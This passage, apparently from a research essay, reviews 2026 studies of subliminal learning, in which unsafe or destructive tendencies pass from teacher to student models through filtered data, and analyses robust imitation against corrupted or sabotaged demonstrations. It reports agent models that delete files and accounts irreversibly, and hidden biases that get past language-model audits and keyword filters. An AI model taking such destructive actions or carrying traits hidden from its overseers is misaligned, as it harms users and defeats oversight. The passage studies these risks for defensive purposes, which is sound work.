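*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) summarises the original explanation of subliminal learning, which relies on the teacher and student starting from nearly the same parameters. Suppose the teacher acquired its trait through a small change to its parameters, which also slightly altered the numbers it writes. A small training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's then tends to move the student's parameters in the same direction as the teacher's change, so the student tends to acquire the trait too. The proof covers only one training step.

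Two studies from 2026 found that harmful behaviour can transfer in the same way as a fondness for cats. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained teacher models to give unsafe or untruthful answers on one narrow kind of task. The teachers then answered ordinary questions, and a language model removed any answers that still looked misaligned. Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time before training on the remaining answers and 57.6% afterwards. The rate was 25.6% when the training data was answers to mathematics problems instead.

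Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, studied software-using agents with a teacher model that had learned to delete files and accounts when milder options were available. The teacher then wrote plans for tasks that called for no deletion, and the researchers discarded every plan that contained a word such as "remove" or named a destructive tool. Student models trained on the remaining plans chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rate was 6.9% for students whose teacher had learned from the same tasks with reversible actions instead of deletions.

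That average comes from three training runs with widely varying rates of 8.8%, 37.8% and 59.8%. But the effect also appeared when agents could investigate before acting and their actions took effect. Those students irreversibly destroyed something in about 34% of episodes, compared with 11% for the students of the reversible-action teacher.

Having a language model audit the filtered plans did not help. It removed only one plan, and students trained on the rest were, on average, just as destructive. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filtering itself might pass on the bias. The original filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans but almost none of the control teachers', so which tasks remained could reflect the bias even if every remaining plan is harmless. This can't be the whole explanation, since the bias also passed between larger models whose plans mostly survived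 the filter.

Other work shows the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters. It appeared only with LoRA, a widely used method that saves computing resources by training a small add-on to the model, and was weak if the add-on was too small or too large. It also depended on using the same system prompt during and after training. For example, a student of a wolf-loving teacher, trained with Qwen's default system prompt, named wolves up to 50% of the time with that prompt but at most 13% of the time with no system prompt. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that the standard recipe worked in only one of four models.

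These limits may not apply to other kinds of data. Nief and colleagues found no transfer through numbers in Llama 3.1, but *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a preference for tigers passed to Llama-3.1-8B through paraphrased text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), which also used paraphrases, two of five animal preferences transferred strongly. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the finding to models that process images. But both studies of harmful behaviour trained their models with LoRA, so whether such behaviour would survive full training is unknown.

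Taking demonstrations from people or from an unrelated model may not be enough, though it would avoid the problem if a shared starting point were necessary. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which a dataset of concise answers carried biases between model families, and none of the defences tested could reliably detect them. Human demonstrations also can't remove tendencies the model already had. The untouched Llama-3.1-8B gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, which would be enough to fill a 5% selection if those answers scored highest.

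When Askin and colleagues retrained misaligned students with a well-behaved teacher, the students' rates of misaligned answers fell close to the original model's. That may be good enough for a chatbot, but a quantilizer with q = 1% would need a rate of one in 100,000, which is far lower than the experiment tested for.

### Learning from corrupted data without finding the corruption

Robust imitation aims to learn well from a contaminated archive without identifying the bad items. Liu and colleagues, whose method learns from the batch of data with the median loss, assumed that an adversary may replace any share ε of the demonstrations, below one half, with anything at all. The method works because most batches stay clean. With 60,000 demonstrations and ε = 1%, it uses batches of 33, which makes about 1,800 batches. The 600 corrupted demonstrations can spoil at most a third of them, so the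 median batch always has clean batches on both sides of it, however extreme the corrupted data is. (The batch size must be at most 1/(3ε), which drops below one demonstration once ε exceeds a third, so the recipe doesn't reach all the way to one half.)

The analysed version of the method compares candidate policies in pairs. For each batch, it calculates how much worse one policy fits the data than the other, then takes the median of these differences across batches. It searches for the policy whose worst median against any other candidate is smallest. The proof bounds the average squared total variation distance between this policy and the expert's. The bound has one term inversely proportional to the number of demonstrations, another roughly proportional to ε, and a third that allows for imperfect optimisation.

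Because the limit applies to the squared distance, η may be as large as a multiple of √ε. If 0.1% of the demonstrations are corrupt, √ε is about 3%. The proof doesn't specify the multiple, but if it is close to one, η/q is above 100% at q = 1% and the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing √ε to 0.001% would require a contamination rate of one in 10 billion.

The average is also taken over the situations the expert meets. Suppose every demonstration in one rare situation is corrupt. The model then has no clean examples of that situation to learn from, and if it arises once in 1,000 decisions, the model can act harmfully every time while adding only 0.001 to the average. The experiments don't address this danger, because they measured total reward on simulated robots, and the corrupted actions were random or at the limits of the robot's range rather than chosen to score well.

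A sharper proof could not remove the difficulty entirely. Suppose 1% of an archive of trades follows an unusual and very profitable pattern. Honest traders might trade this way 1% of the time, or a saboteur might have added those records. The archive is the same either way, so a method that uses only the archive must produce the same model in both cases, and its η must be 0.5% or more in at least one of them. A method that ignores the pattern is safe from the saboteur but may lose the best honest trades, which a quantilizer is supposed to find.

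Distinguishing brilliant actions from sabotage requires information from outside the archive of demonstrations. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) uses a small set of verified demonstrations and gives more weight to recordings that resemble them. This helps if the verified set includes some of the rare, high-scoring actions. Otherwise, the method may give brilliant actions as little weight as sabotage.

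A designer can also avoid dividing η by q by selecting from the cleaned list before training the model, as Carey did. The model's probability of harm is then at most its own imitation error, because no selection follows training. That error will be larger, because the model has fewer examples. If it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, as the first part of Liu and colleagues' limit implies, keeping 1% of the data makes it ten times as large, whereas selecting after training could multiply the probability of harm by 100. But selecting first does not protect against traits hidden in the selected demonstrations.
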